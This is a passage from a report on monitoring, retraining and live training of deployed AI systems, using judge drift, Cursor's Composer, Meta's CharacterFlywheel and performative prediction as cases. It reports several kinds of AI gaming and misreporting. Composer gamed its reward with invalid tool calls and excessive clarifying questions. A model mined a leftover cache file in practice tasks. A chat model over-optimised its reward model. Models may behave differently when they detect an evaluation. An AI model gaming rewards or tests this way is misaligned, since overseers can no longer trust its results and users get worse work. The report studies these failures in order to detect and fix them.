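Here p is the judge's pass rate, q₁ is the share of good decisions that it passes and q₀ is the share of bad ones that it fails. For a pass rate of 84.0%, this gives 0.455/0.506, or 90%. The shop has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from claims that employees have also labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable if the judge is weak. For example, if q₁ is 0.6 and q₀ is 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, and a one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

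The same paper describes PPI++, which starts from the approval rate in the employees' labels and uses the judge only to adjust it. Suppose employees approve 88% of a random sample, and the judge passes 83% of that sample but 85% of all claims. PPI++ adds some fraction of the two-point difference to 88%, and the fraction is smaller if the judge is less informative.

Either correction can fail if the judge changes. Suppose the true success rate falls to 87% just as the judge's supplier releases a more lenient version that recognises only half of the bad decisions. The pass rate stays at 84.0%, and the shop's chart shows no decline. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for any loss of agreement between a judge and the people it stands in for, and notes that this can happen even if the judge stays the same, because the cases or the policy may change.

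To tell a changed judge from a changed system, Li uses 200 "anchor" cases that people labelled before monitoring began. The current judge rescores one of them after every five new cases. The monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed. When Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient version, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 cases. With only 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. A team with a few dozen anchors therefore can't assume the judge is unchanged just because the method hasn't raised an alarm.

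Anchors become outdated, like any fixed test set. If the owner's standard changes, a judge whose labels differ from the old ones may be correct. The shop needs both frozen cases to check the judge and new cases to check it against the current goal.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors an AI judge that checks short messages explaining why a title might suit a viewer. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, and the majority decides the correct label. Staff get an alert if the judge's agreement with these labels falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

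This rule lowers the required score in weeks when the messages are hard to rate, but it can lower it too far. If three raters agree with the majority 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, the judge has to reach 80%. If they agree 98%, 85% and 72% of the time, it only has to reach 59%. No alert occurred during a five-week trial, which is consistent with a stable judge but means that the response to an alert hasn't been tested in live use. People reading the weekly sample also found problems that the agreement scores missed, such as confusing messages that met every essential criterion. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

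Test results can also mislead if the monitored system recognises the test. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that a model might appear cooperative whenever it detects an evaluation and pursue other aims when it is unlikely to get caught, but they don't estimate how often this happens in deployed systems. The possibility is still a good reason to audit real claims after the assistant has decided them, instead of relying on invented ones. If the assistant does much better on invented claims than on similar real ones, staff should find out why before they trust the test.

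### Finding the cause

After an alarm, staff should first rule out explanations that are easy to check. For example, a new version of the shop's app may be shrinking customers' photos, which would look like drift on every chart.

A model's results may also worsen because the mix of cases has changed. Davis and colleagues followed a second model at Vanderbilt, which flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. In a typical month of its first year, staff had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who was really at risk. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136, after the hospital had begun to use the model on a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, it was only 22. Since the model had hardly got worse, it would have been odd to retrain it, and more useful to ask whether the wider use was worth the extra screening.

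Comparing the three kinds of chart narrows down the remaining explanations:

| What has changed | Possible cause | First check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | New products or customers that the assistant handles well | Audit extra claims of the new kind | Keep watching |
| Behaviour, with similar inputs | A supplier's update, edited instructions or a growing memory | Run old claims again and compare the decisions | Restore the earlier version or settings |
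| Audit errors, with similar inputs and behaviour | The right answers have changed, or the auditors have become stricter | Have a second employee decide the same claims | Relabel recent claims, then change the instructions or retrain |
| Late outcomes only | A rival's closure or a price rise | Compare with the holdout group | Leave the assistant alone if the holdout group changed too |
| Nothing, but the owner wants something new | A new goal | Read the goal record | Relabel first, then update |

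The table works less well when people and the system keep adapting to each other. Rao and colleagues call research on these human-AI feedback loops insufficient. One workshop participant asked how to document how users change their behaviour because of a system. Another asked what happens to drift monitoring when interventions follow it more closely. If staff adjust the assistant after every bad week, each week's figures describe a slightly different system, and the adjustments can mask a slow change in customers. Logging every adjustment makes such a change easier to spot, as does continuing to send a small group of customers' claims to an unadjusted version.

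### When retraining pays

Suppose the cause is gradual drift that retraining would fix. Let C be the cost of retraining, including the checks before release. Drift adds d percentage points of error a week, and each point costs V a week. If a company retrains every T weeks, the extra error climbs from zero to dT and averages dT/2, so the weekly cost is

$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{dVT}{2}$$

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

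$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{dV}}$$

If C is $20,000, d is 0.4 points and V is $1,000, the best interval is √100, or ten weeks. The company then spends $2,000 a week on retraining and loses $2,000 a week to errors. Retraining every five weeks or every twenty would cost $5,000 a week instead of $4,000, so rough estimates are good enough. If each model takes three weeks to train and approve, it is already three weeks out of date when it goes live. This adds $1,200 a week whatever the interval, which may justify a faster process but doesn't change the best interval.

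The model assumes that drift is steady, that retraining removes all of it and that every point of error costs the same. These assumptions can fail, for example if fraudsters find a new trick overnight or if claim patterns change every Christmas and then change back. Some errors are also too serious to average with the rest. If the assistant starts refusing refunds that the law requires, the shop should restrict it at once rather than wait for week ten.

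Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, would replace the calendar with a rule based on evidence:

$$P(\text{shift})>\frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of leaving a shifted model in place}}$$

If the same company suspects a sudden three-point fall in accuracy ten weeks before its next planned retraining, and waiting would cost $30,000 if the fall is real, it should retrain now if it is more than 67% sure that the fall is real. Katz supports the rule with reasoning and examples rather than an experiment, and concedes that it can't be used to decide when nobody can estimate the costs.

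Simple triggers have done worse than a calendar in experiments. Dasari gave several policies 5, 10 or 20 retrainings to use on a stream of artificial data whose correct answers changed halfway through. These are the average accuracies after the change, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings:

| When to retrain | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
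| When the error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical detector finds a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy often used up its retrainings responding to random noise before anything had changed, while the detector tended to miss gradual change. The triggers' lead under recurring change could be due to chance. When each retraining took slightly longer than the scheduled interval between retrainings, the schedule had to skip every second one, so only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings happened.

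These results are a good argument against crude triggers but a weaker one against Katz's rule, which includes costs that Dasari's triggers left out. The accuracy figures also don't account for the retrainings a policy avoided. Dasari tested a simple linear model that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, whereas the shop may wait weeks for it. When that model also updated after every case, the choice of policy made no practical difference.

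*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does account for the cost of retraining. It forecasts how the current model and possible replacements would perform, then retrains only if the expected benefit is large enough, allowing for uncertainty in the forecast. The method had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets. On the electricity price dataset, one common change detector retrained once on average whether the cost of retraining was low or high. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best number of retrainings would have been 5.6 and 0, respectively.

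Regol and colleagues also prove that the best schedule over T periods contains at most

$$T-\sqrt{\alpha/L}$$

retrainings. Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and L is the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate. For the company above, α is 0.2 and L is 0.004, so the limit is about T − 7. If it plans to replace the whole system within eight weeks, it shouldn't retrain at all. The simple cost model is stricter, because under steady drift even one retraining pays for itself only over 14 weeks or more.

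Other work suggests that many teams could retrain less often. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that models trained on many time series at once often stayed accurate across a wide range of retraining intervals. On nine years of loan data, Rahman and Tabassum used drift and accuracy thresholds to choose between doing nothing, adjusting the model's probabilities and retraining it. This cost 12 units, compared with 45 for retraining every year, and ranked borrowers only slightly less accurately. However, they chose the thresholds using data from all nine years, which a lender wouldn't have in advance.

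For a model that stays fixed between updates, a sensible default is to retrain on a schedule based on the cost calculation, and earlier if an audit confirms a costly change that new data would fix. Dasari suggests testing such a combination but didn't test one.

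## Connecting feedback to the system, from edited rules to live training

Retraining is only one way to act on what monitoring finds. Suppose the shop's audits show that fraudsters have begun to use AI-generated photos in glassware claims. The manager could ask employees to handle these claims instead of the assistant, or edit the assistant's instructions so that it escalates every glassware claim above 20 euros. If the assistant has a memory (a store of written lessons that it searches before each decision), it could add a note about the fakes. Developers could also retrain the model next quarter on claims that employees have checked, or update it daily on new claims for as long as it is in use.

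### Speed, reversal and the spread of errors

These routes are in order of automation:

| Route | How soon it takes effect | How to reverse it | How to inspect it | How far an error spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People read reports and decide | Hours to weeks | Decide differently | Ask them, or read their notes | The cases those people handle |
| People edit rules, thresholds or instructions | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text or number | Read the change, then test its effects | Every case the rule covers, at once |
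| The system stores lessons in memory | The next case | Delete the lesson and anything derived from it | Read the entries, if there aren't too many | Every case that calls up the lesson, in every agent that shares the memory |
| Developers retrain periodically | Days to months | Restore the old model, which loses the good changes too | Only by testing | Potentially any case |
| Training continues on live use | Hours | Restore an earlier version and discard the data from the bad one | Only by testing, in the few hours between releases | Potentially any case, and the next version's training data |

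The biggest practical difference is whether feedback changes text or weights. If a sentence about glassware turns out to be wrong, the manager can find and delete it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that knowledge held in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, so most deployed agents rely on stores that people can read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that an edit to a model's weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote. Developers who kept a copy of the old model can restore it, but they can't remove one lesson and keep the rest.

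Readable text can still have unexpected effects. A warning about fake glassware might make the assistant flag claims for chipped plates too. The manager should run some old claims through the edited assistant before she trusts it, just as she would after retraining.

### What an agent can learn without training

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested the memory route with simulated bank customers. An agent had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it attempted each of 97 tasks four times. After an attempt it could write a short rule into its memory, of the form "when this happens, do that", and search for the rule later. The model's weights never changed. These are the average success rates:

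| Feedback after each attempt | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Whether the attempt succeeded | 10.3% | Not tested |
| The correct actions too, after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

If the agent knew only that it had failed, it was allowed to record what to avoid but not what to do instead, which kept it from storing confident guesses. Mistral Large did even better, at 28.9%, when it read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built. Useful lessons can therefore pass from one agent to another, and presumably wrong ones can too.

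The test favoured the method because tasks repeated and the feedback was always correct. In real use, a customer who complains about a refusal may be a cheat. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system. They say it avoids the need for training equipment, the risk that new training erases old abilities, and new safety tests for every update. But memory can also fail slowly, and they cite research in which condensing an agent's context silently dropped some of the limits on its behaviour.

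In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared memory with training. They gave a small open model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code library and correcting queries to one database. Without learning from earlier tasks, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward, raised the success rate to 37.0%. Keeping past attempts in the model's context, the text it reads before it acts, raised the rate to 49.4% without this training and 51.6% with it.

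On the database tasks, access to past attempts also made agents increasingly likely to submit an answer without running a single query to check it. Adding reinforcement learning restored the checks. The shop should watch for similar shortcuts, since an assistant with a hundred remembered cases of cracked bowls might stop looking closely at the photo.

Text seems to work less well for teaching judgement. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) used experts' comments to improve a model that scores outputs in the experts' place. Learning from the comments in context closed only about a third of the performance gap, while fine-tuning closed all or nearly all of it. The experiments covered only two tasks, but it seems reasonable for the shop to write down facts and known tricks, and use training for skills its staff find hard to put into words, such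 as telling a genuine complaint from a rehearsed one.

A lesson the agent writes can be tested before it takes effect. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) uses a small set of test cases to decide whether a revised memory should replace the old one.

### Changed goals and changed worlds

When a goal changes, somebody usually knows and can say so. An edited instruction takes effect on the next claim and leaves a readable record. Training could pick up the change only from feedback signals, which may not contain it.

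The edit won't last if training continues on the old goal. Suppose the shop was training its assistant on live claims, and rewarding it for closing them quickly, when the owner stopped putting speed first. The reward would keep making the assistant faster and might soon cancel out her new instruction. She should pause live training, change the reward and relabel recent claims before resuming training.

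Some systems have no instructions to edit. If a model gives each payment a fraud score, its owner can raise the threshold for blocking payments, which reduces false alarms but misses more fraud, or lower it for the opposite effect. She may need new labels and a retrained model if she wants to rank payments differently, for example because she now cares more about large losses than about the number of frauds.

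How to update a deployed system depends on how much has changed. An edit or a stored lesson is enough when a single fact changes, such as the address for returns. Retraining makes more sense when thousands of small patterns have shifted and nobody could list them. It is too slow for a kind of fraud that first appeared this morning, but a temporary rule can send suspicious claims to employees until the developers have enough examples to retrain on.

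Live training is worth its risks only if the world changes quickly, mistakes do little harm and outcomes arrive soon. The shop waits six months to learn whether customers stay. If it released a new assistant every five hours, it would go through nearly 900 versions before the first one's results came in.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programming is a better candidate, because people often find out within minutes whether code works. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor was training its Composer model on live use. Cursor's coding tool took the name Grok Build that November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

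Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, also said that a model sometimes works out that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real use avoids both problems.

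Each cycle has five steps:

1. Software in the coding tool records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.

2. Cursor's data systems turn the responses into rewards.

3. The training system calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely, and applies the changes.

4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.

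5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and its first users begin the next cycle.

The whole process takes about five hours, so users can meet several versions in a day. The speed is partly a mathematical requirement, which is easier to see in Cursor's earlier model, Tab. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer can accept it or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

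$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To raise the average reward J, training moves the weights θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J=E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here, s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action. The formula makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. But the average has to be over actions chosen by the model being trained, known as on-policy data. After an update, the recorded suggestions come from a slightly different model, so averaging over them no longer gives exactly the right update. Cursor has to release the new model to get fresh suggestions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

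The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer distractions.

Composer's rewards are noisier, and Jackson and colleagues say its training needs large batches to make any progress, even with on-policy data. Older data would also make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In the A/B tests of Composer 1.5, lasting edits rose and dissatisfied follow-ups fell, each by 2% to 3%, and reply time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company reported them about its own product without giving the number of users or the margins of error. The tests also don't show whether a five-hour cycle works better than a weekly one.

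### How Composer avoided bad scores

Tab's reward deliberately gives zero for showing nothing, but Composer's reward contained similar loopholes by accident. Composer calls tools that read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task, because a discarded example could not count against it. Training made failed attempts less likely but never penalised invalid calls, so those presumably became more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

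The clarifying questions that Composer asked to put off risky edits were harder to deal with. Such questions are useful when a programmer's request is ambiguous, so Cursor couldn't penalise all of them. But the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, so Cursor adjusted it to stabilise the edit rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will object. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a model that earns more of it must be better, and developers can learn from each attempted hack what to repair.

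That condition is hard to meet, because users object to failures they can see, not to hidden bugs, and in simulations chatbots have learned to please people by manipulating them. Cursor's example of the clarifying questions is also weak support for the argument, because staff found the problem by monitoring edits, not through complaints. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that had to rebuild deleted features in practice tasks. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it, which Cursor's monitoring tools detected. Real users are a useful extra check on quick and visible failures, but Cursor would still need audits to find the rest.

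The feedback may improve as tasks get longer. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours to judge a finished piece of work, which would give fewer but clearer signals. Cursor reports that trillions of tokens of its data, including users' interactions with code and software tools, also went into training another model, Grok 4.5, which does legal and financial work as well as coding. Any distortion in that data could therefore affect people who have never used Cursor's coding tool.

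### Fifteen versions of a chat character

Meta used a slower loop that involved more people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight came after the public launch in July 2024.

The stated goal was to increase engagement, which Meta measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. It makes sense to look at both because a version that drove casual users away could raise depth.

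Developers can't calculate how a small change in a model's weights will alter people's habits, so Meta trained reward models to stand in for engagement. After each release, it filtered the new conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. The reward model learned to give each reply a score, r, so that the chance of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B was

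$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Developers fine-tuned the chat model on high-scoring replies, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores further. Candidate models that passed automated tests and a safety review went into a seven-day A/B test, in which each version typically received 10% of the traffic.

Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains in a single test were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

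Fresh data helped Meta too. In one A/B test of two copies of a model, the copy trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more engagement depth than the copy trained on conversations with earlier versions.

The reward models also went out of date within months. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the logged conversations from its own batch, but on only 57.5% of those from December. For live chats with annotators, agreement fell from 60.8% to 51.3%, barely better than guessing. Training on newer data raised the December figures to 74.2% for logged conversations and 66.9% for live chats. Meta had kept its guidelines for annotators nearly constant, so a change in the standard probably doesn't explain the drop. The conversations had changed, and a team that kept using the September model would have been optimising for a poor estimate of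 people's choices.

### When the reward model was wrong

Before each release, Meta checked how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old one's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on conversations from real users. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but in the A/B test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored too highly. The win rate on internal conversations had fallen to 43.7%, which was a warning sign. The replies also contained far more emojis. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a sign of trouble, and it aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%.

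Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. This fits the explanation, although a limit based on one failure may not suit another product or even a later reward model. The shop could likewise hold back any version that does surprisingly well on the training measure but worse in the independent audit.

Unlike Cursor, Meta decided against using people's reactions directly as rewards for reinforcement learning, and used predictions of those reactions only to help choose replies for fine-tuning. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when characters tend to flatter them and say goodnight, so rewarding thumbs-ups would have encouraged flattery. Users also seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did give one to the answer that followed, which would have taught the model to give long answers instead of asking. Cursor's reward for Composer had the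 opposite effect, and the model asked too many questions.

Removing a bad incentive from the reward doesn't always stop the behavior. Meta once hid all emojis from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. The chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so Meta had to clean those up as well.

### Was engagement the right goal?

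Meta could tell that version 12 had failed because the A/B test measured actual engagement rather than the reward model's estimate of it. But engagement is also a proxy for the entertainment, social connection and well-being that Nie and colleagues say the chats serve, and the engagement figures don't measure whether the extra activity provided any of these.

One argument for using it is that people open these chats by choice, and they will leave if a character is boring or keeps refusing harmless requests. False refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% of replies to real users, and most users would probably welcome that.

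Engagement figures can look the same for someone who is having fun and someone who is lonely and can't stop. In the 28-day study run with OpenAI, daily personal conversations with a chatbot moved people's preferences away from humans. A seven-day test is too short to show whether Meta's characters do the same. Facebook's experiment with clickbait showed that content can raise activity for a month but lower it over two years.

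Meta could have tested whether users were better off by keeping a random group on an older version for several months, and asking both groups how they felt about the time they had spent and whether they were seeing their friends more or less. Without that comparison, CharacterFlywheel is good evidence that a feedback loop can raise a chosen metric among millions of people, but very weak evidence that it benefited them.

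### Learning from what users write next

Cursor and Meta both reduce people's reactions to scores. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that real use mostly produces text, such as error messages or descriptions of what happened, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't use directly. Users' follow-up messages are the most plentiful example. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model classify the messages in a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of them, the user tried again with some feedback on the previous answer, while 1.25% expressed praise.

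Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), comes in two forms. In one, the model reads the user's complaint and rewrites its earlier reply. Training then treats the rewrite (y⁺) as better than the original (y⁻) and increases

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,p)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

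Here x is the conversation up to that point, p is a short description of the user's tastes drawn from past chats, π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply training separates the two replies. The expression rises as the model becomes more likely to give the rewrite and less likely to give the original reply.

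The other form works for requests without a follow-up. The model generates 64 replies to each, and a reward model, given the description of the user, selects the best and the worst for training.

Jin and colleagues tested both on real requests by asking an AI judge to compare each model's reply with the one ChatGPT had originally given:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original reply |
|---|---|
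| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |
| Rewards based on the user's tastes | 51.3% |

Ten human judges also preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one, in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. Judging by the table, though, the words of the complaints accounted for less than a third of the gain from guided rewriting, since most of it appeared even when the model couldn't see what the user had said. When Jin and colleagues stopped using a reward model to remove poor examples, the improvement shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5, so which users' feedback counted depended on an existing standard for a good answer. They also trained on a fixed set of old conversations, so the results don't show what would happen in a live loop.

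Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite and the reward model. One of their examples is a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES" and then adds an explanation, and the user complains. The researchers show the same model the complaint in advance and see how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. If o is the follow-up message, the training signal for token yᵢ is

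$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

where y_{<i} is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the chance of "YES" rises from 70% to 90% when the model knows about the complaint, and the chance of the comma that begins the explanation falls from 60% to 3%. The signals are then about +0.25 and −3.0. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the explanation much less likely, even without the complaint in view. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from a better-informed copy of itself.

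Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained signs of feedback, and trained one of them on a random sample as well. These are the scores for that model, Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before | After selected chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
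| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but require no human labelling. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on general requests and lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding.

In a separate test, a model learned from simulated users as it talked to them. After 250 interactions, the researchers reversed the user's preference, for example from short and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The model soon unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. This is encouraging for handling changing goals, but the preference changed abruptly and the simulated user expressed the new one consistently.

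The method seems less suited to work that requires investigation. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a version of self-distillation lowered the average success rate from 28.8% to 27.1%. A copy of the model that has already seen a successful attempt has less need to look anything up, so a model trained to imitate it may learn to skip the search. Cursor uses a related technique more narrowly. If Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training system inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model to act as though the reminder had been there. The developers choose which behaviour to correct, so they have more control than they would if any user's message could serve as the hint.

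That control matters because, as Kleine Buening and colleagues warn, self-distillation can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model. A fraudster whose refund claim the shop has refused may reply that the assistant should have paid. Once the assistant has read that message, it may be less likely to refuse, and training would carry the change over to other customers' claims. Since buyers don't complain about refunds they didn't deserve, the assistant would become more lenient even if most complaints were honest.

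The shop could let follow-up messages shape the assistant's wording and the order of its questions, which the goal record already leaves to customers' reactions. It should train decisions about whether to pay only on claims that employees have checked. To guide how the model interprets feedback, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that shows it the follow-up. The shop might add that a demand for money isn't evidence that a refusal was wrong, but it would have to test whether the assistant learned to make that distinction.

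## Retraining on data the system has influenced

Even if employees check every claim in the training data and label it correctly, the assistant still influences which claims people submit. Each version is therefore fitted to conditions that its own release then changes. For example, once cheats notice that the assistant pays small claims with photos, they send many fake photos of cheap items. The next version trains on that month's claims and learns to distrust such photos. The cheats then move on to another trick, while honest customers with a broken cup have to wait.

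*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast changes what people do, which undermines the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will match the outcome it causes.

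### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the data that people produce once model θ is in use. D is called the distribution map. Developers rarely know it, and can observe D(θ) only by releasing θ. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

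$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;E_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on a case z. Each new model is the best fit to data that the previous model helped to produce.

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces after release gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is judged on the data its own release would produce. The two can differ, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Half the views on a video service are of comedies and half are of documentaries. If the service predicted a 50% completion rate for every video, viewers would finish 60% of the comedies and 40% of the documentaries. The service promotes videos with high predictions, so each point a prediction is above 50% adds 0.3 points to the true completion rate, and each point below subtracts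 0.3.

| Model | Prediction for comedies | True rate for comedies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The predictions for documentaries mirror these. The optimal model exaggerates, and this lowers its error because it pushes viewers towards comedies, which makes them easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" means only that the predictions fit well after release, and viewers might have been happier without the model's influence.

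Developers can test for stability by retraining on current data and checking whether the new model does any better. Testing for optimality is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that it requires comparing the model with every alternative on the data that each alternative would produce. Most research has therefore aimed for stability, but a stable model can be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which retraining converges to the available model with the highest loss after release. Developers couldn't detect this from the data that model produces, because every alternative performs worse on that data.

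### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must rise steeply enough on either side of the best fit, so that the data clearly favour one model. The loss must also change smoothly as the data change. Finally, a small change in the model must cause only a small change in people's behaviour, so that the successors of two deployed models differ less than the original two did. If each round of retraining leaves 60% of the difference, the distance to the stable model falls to 60%, 36% and then 22% of its original size. If any one of the three conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge.

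The strength of the system's influence on its data affects whether retraining converges, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that it also determines whether developers can attach valid error ranges to predictions once retraining has settled.

The condition of weak influence is hard to meet for a recommender, which may have more effect on what people click than the quality of the items does. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still work if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Take a music service that predicts how long people will listen to each song x, relative to the average song. Let s(x) be the song's quality and f_t(x) the current model's prediction. The service promotes songs with high predictions, so the average listening time is

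$$E[Y\mid x]=\alpha\,s(x)+\beta f_t(x)$$

Here α is the strength of the stable signal and β the strength of the model's influence. The developers train the next model f to minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions, known as regularisation:

$$E\big[(f(x)-Y)^2+\delta f(x)^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to f(x) to zero gives (1 + δ)f(x) = E[Y | x], so the update is

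$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{\alpha\,s(x)+\beta f_t(x)}{1+\delta}$$

If the first model predicts zero for every song, each later one is a multiple of s. These are the multiples when α is 0.2:

| Influence β | Penalty δ | First update | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.95 | Grows without limit |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.08 |

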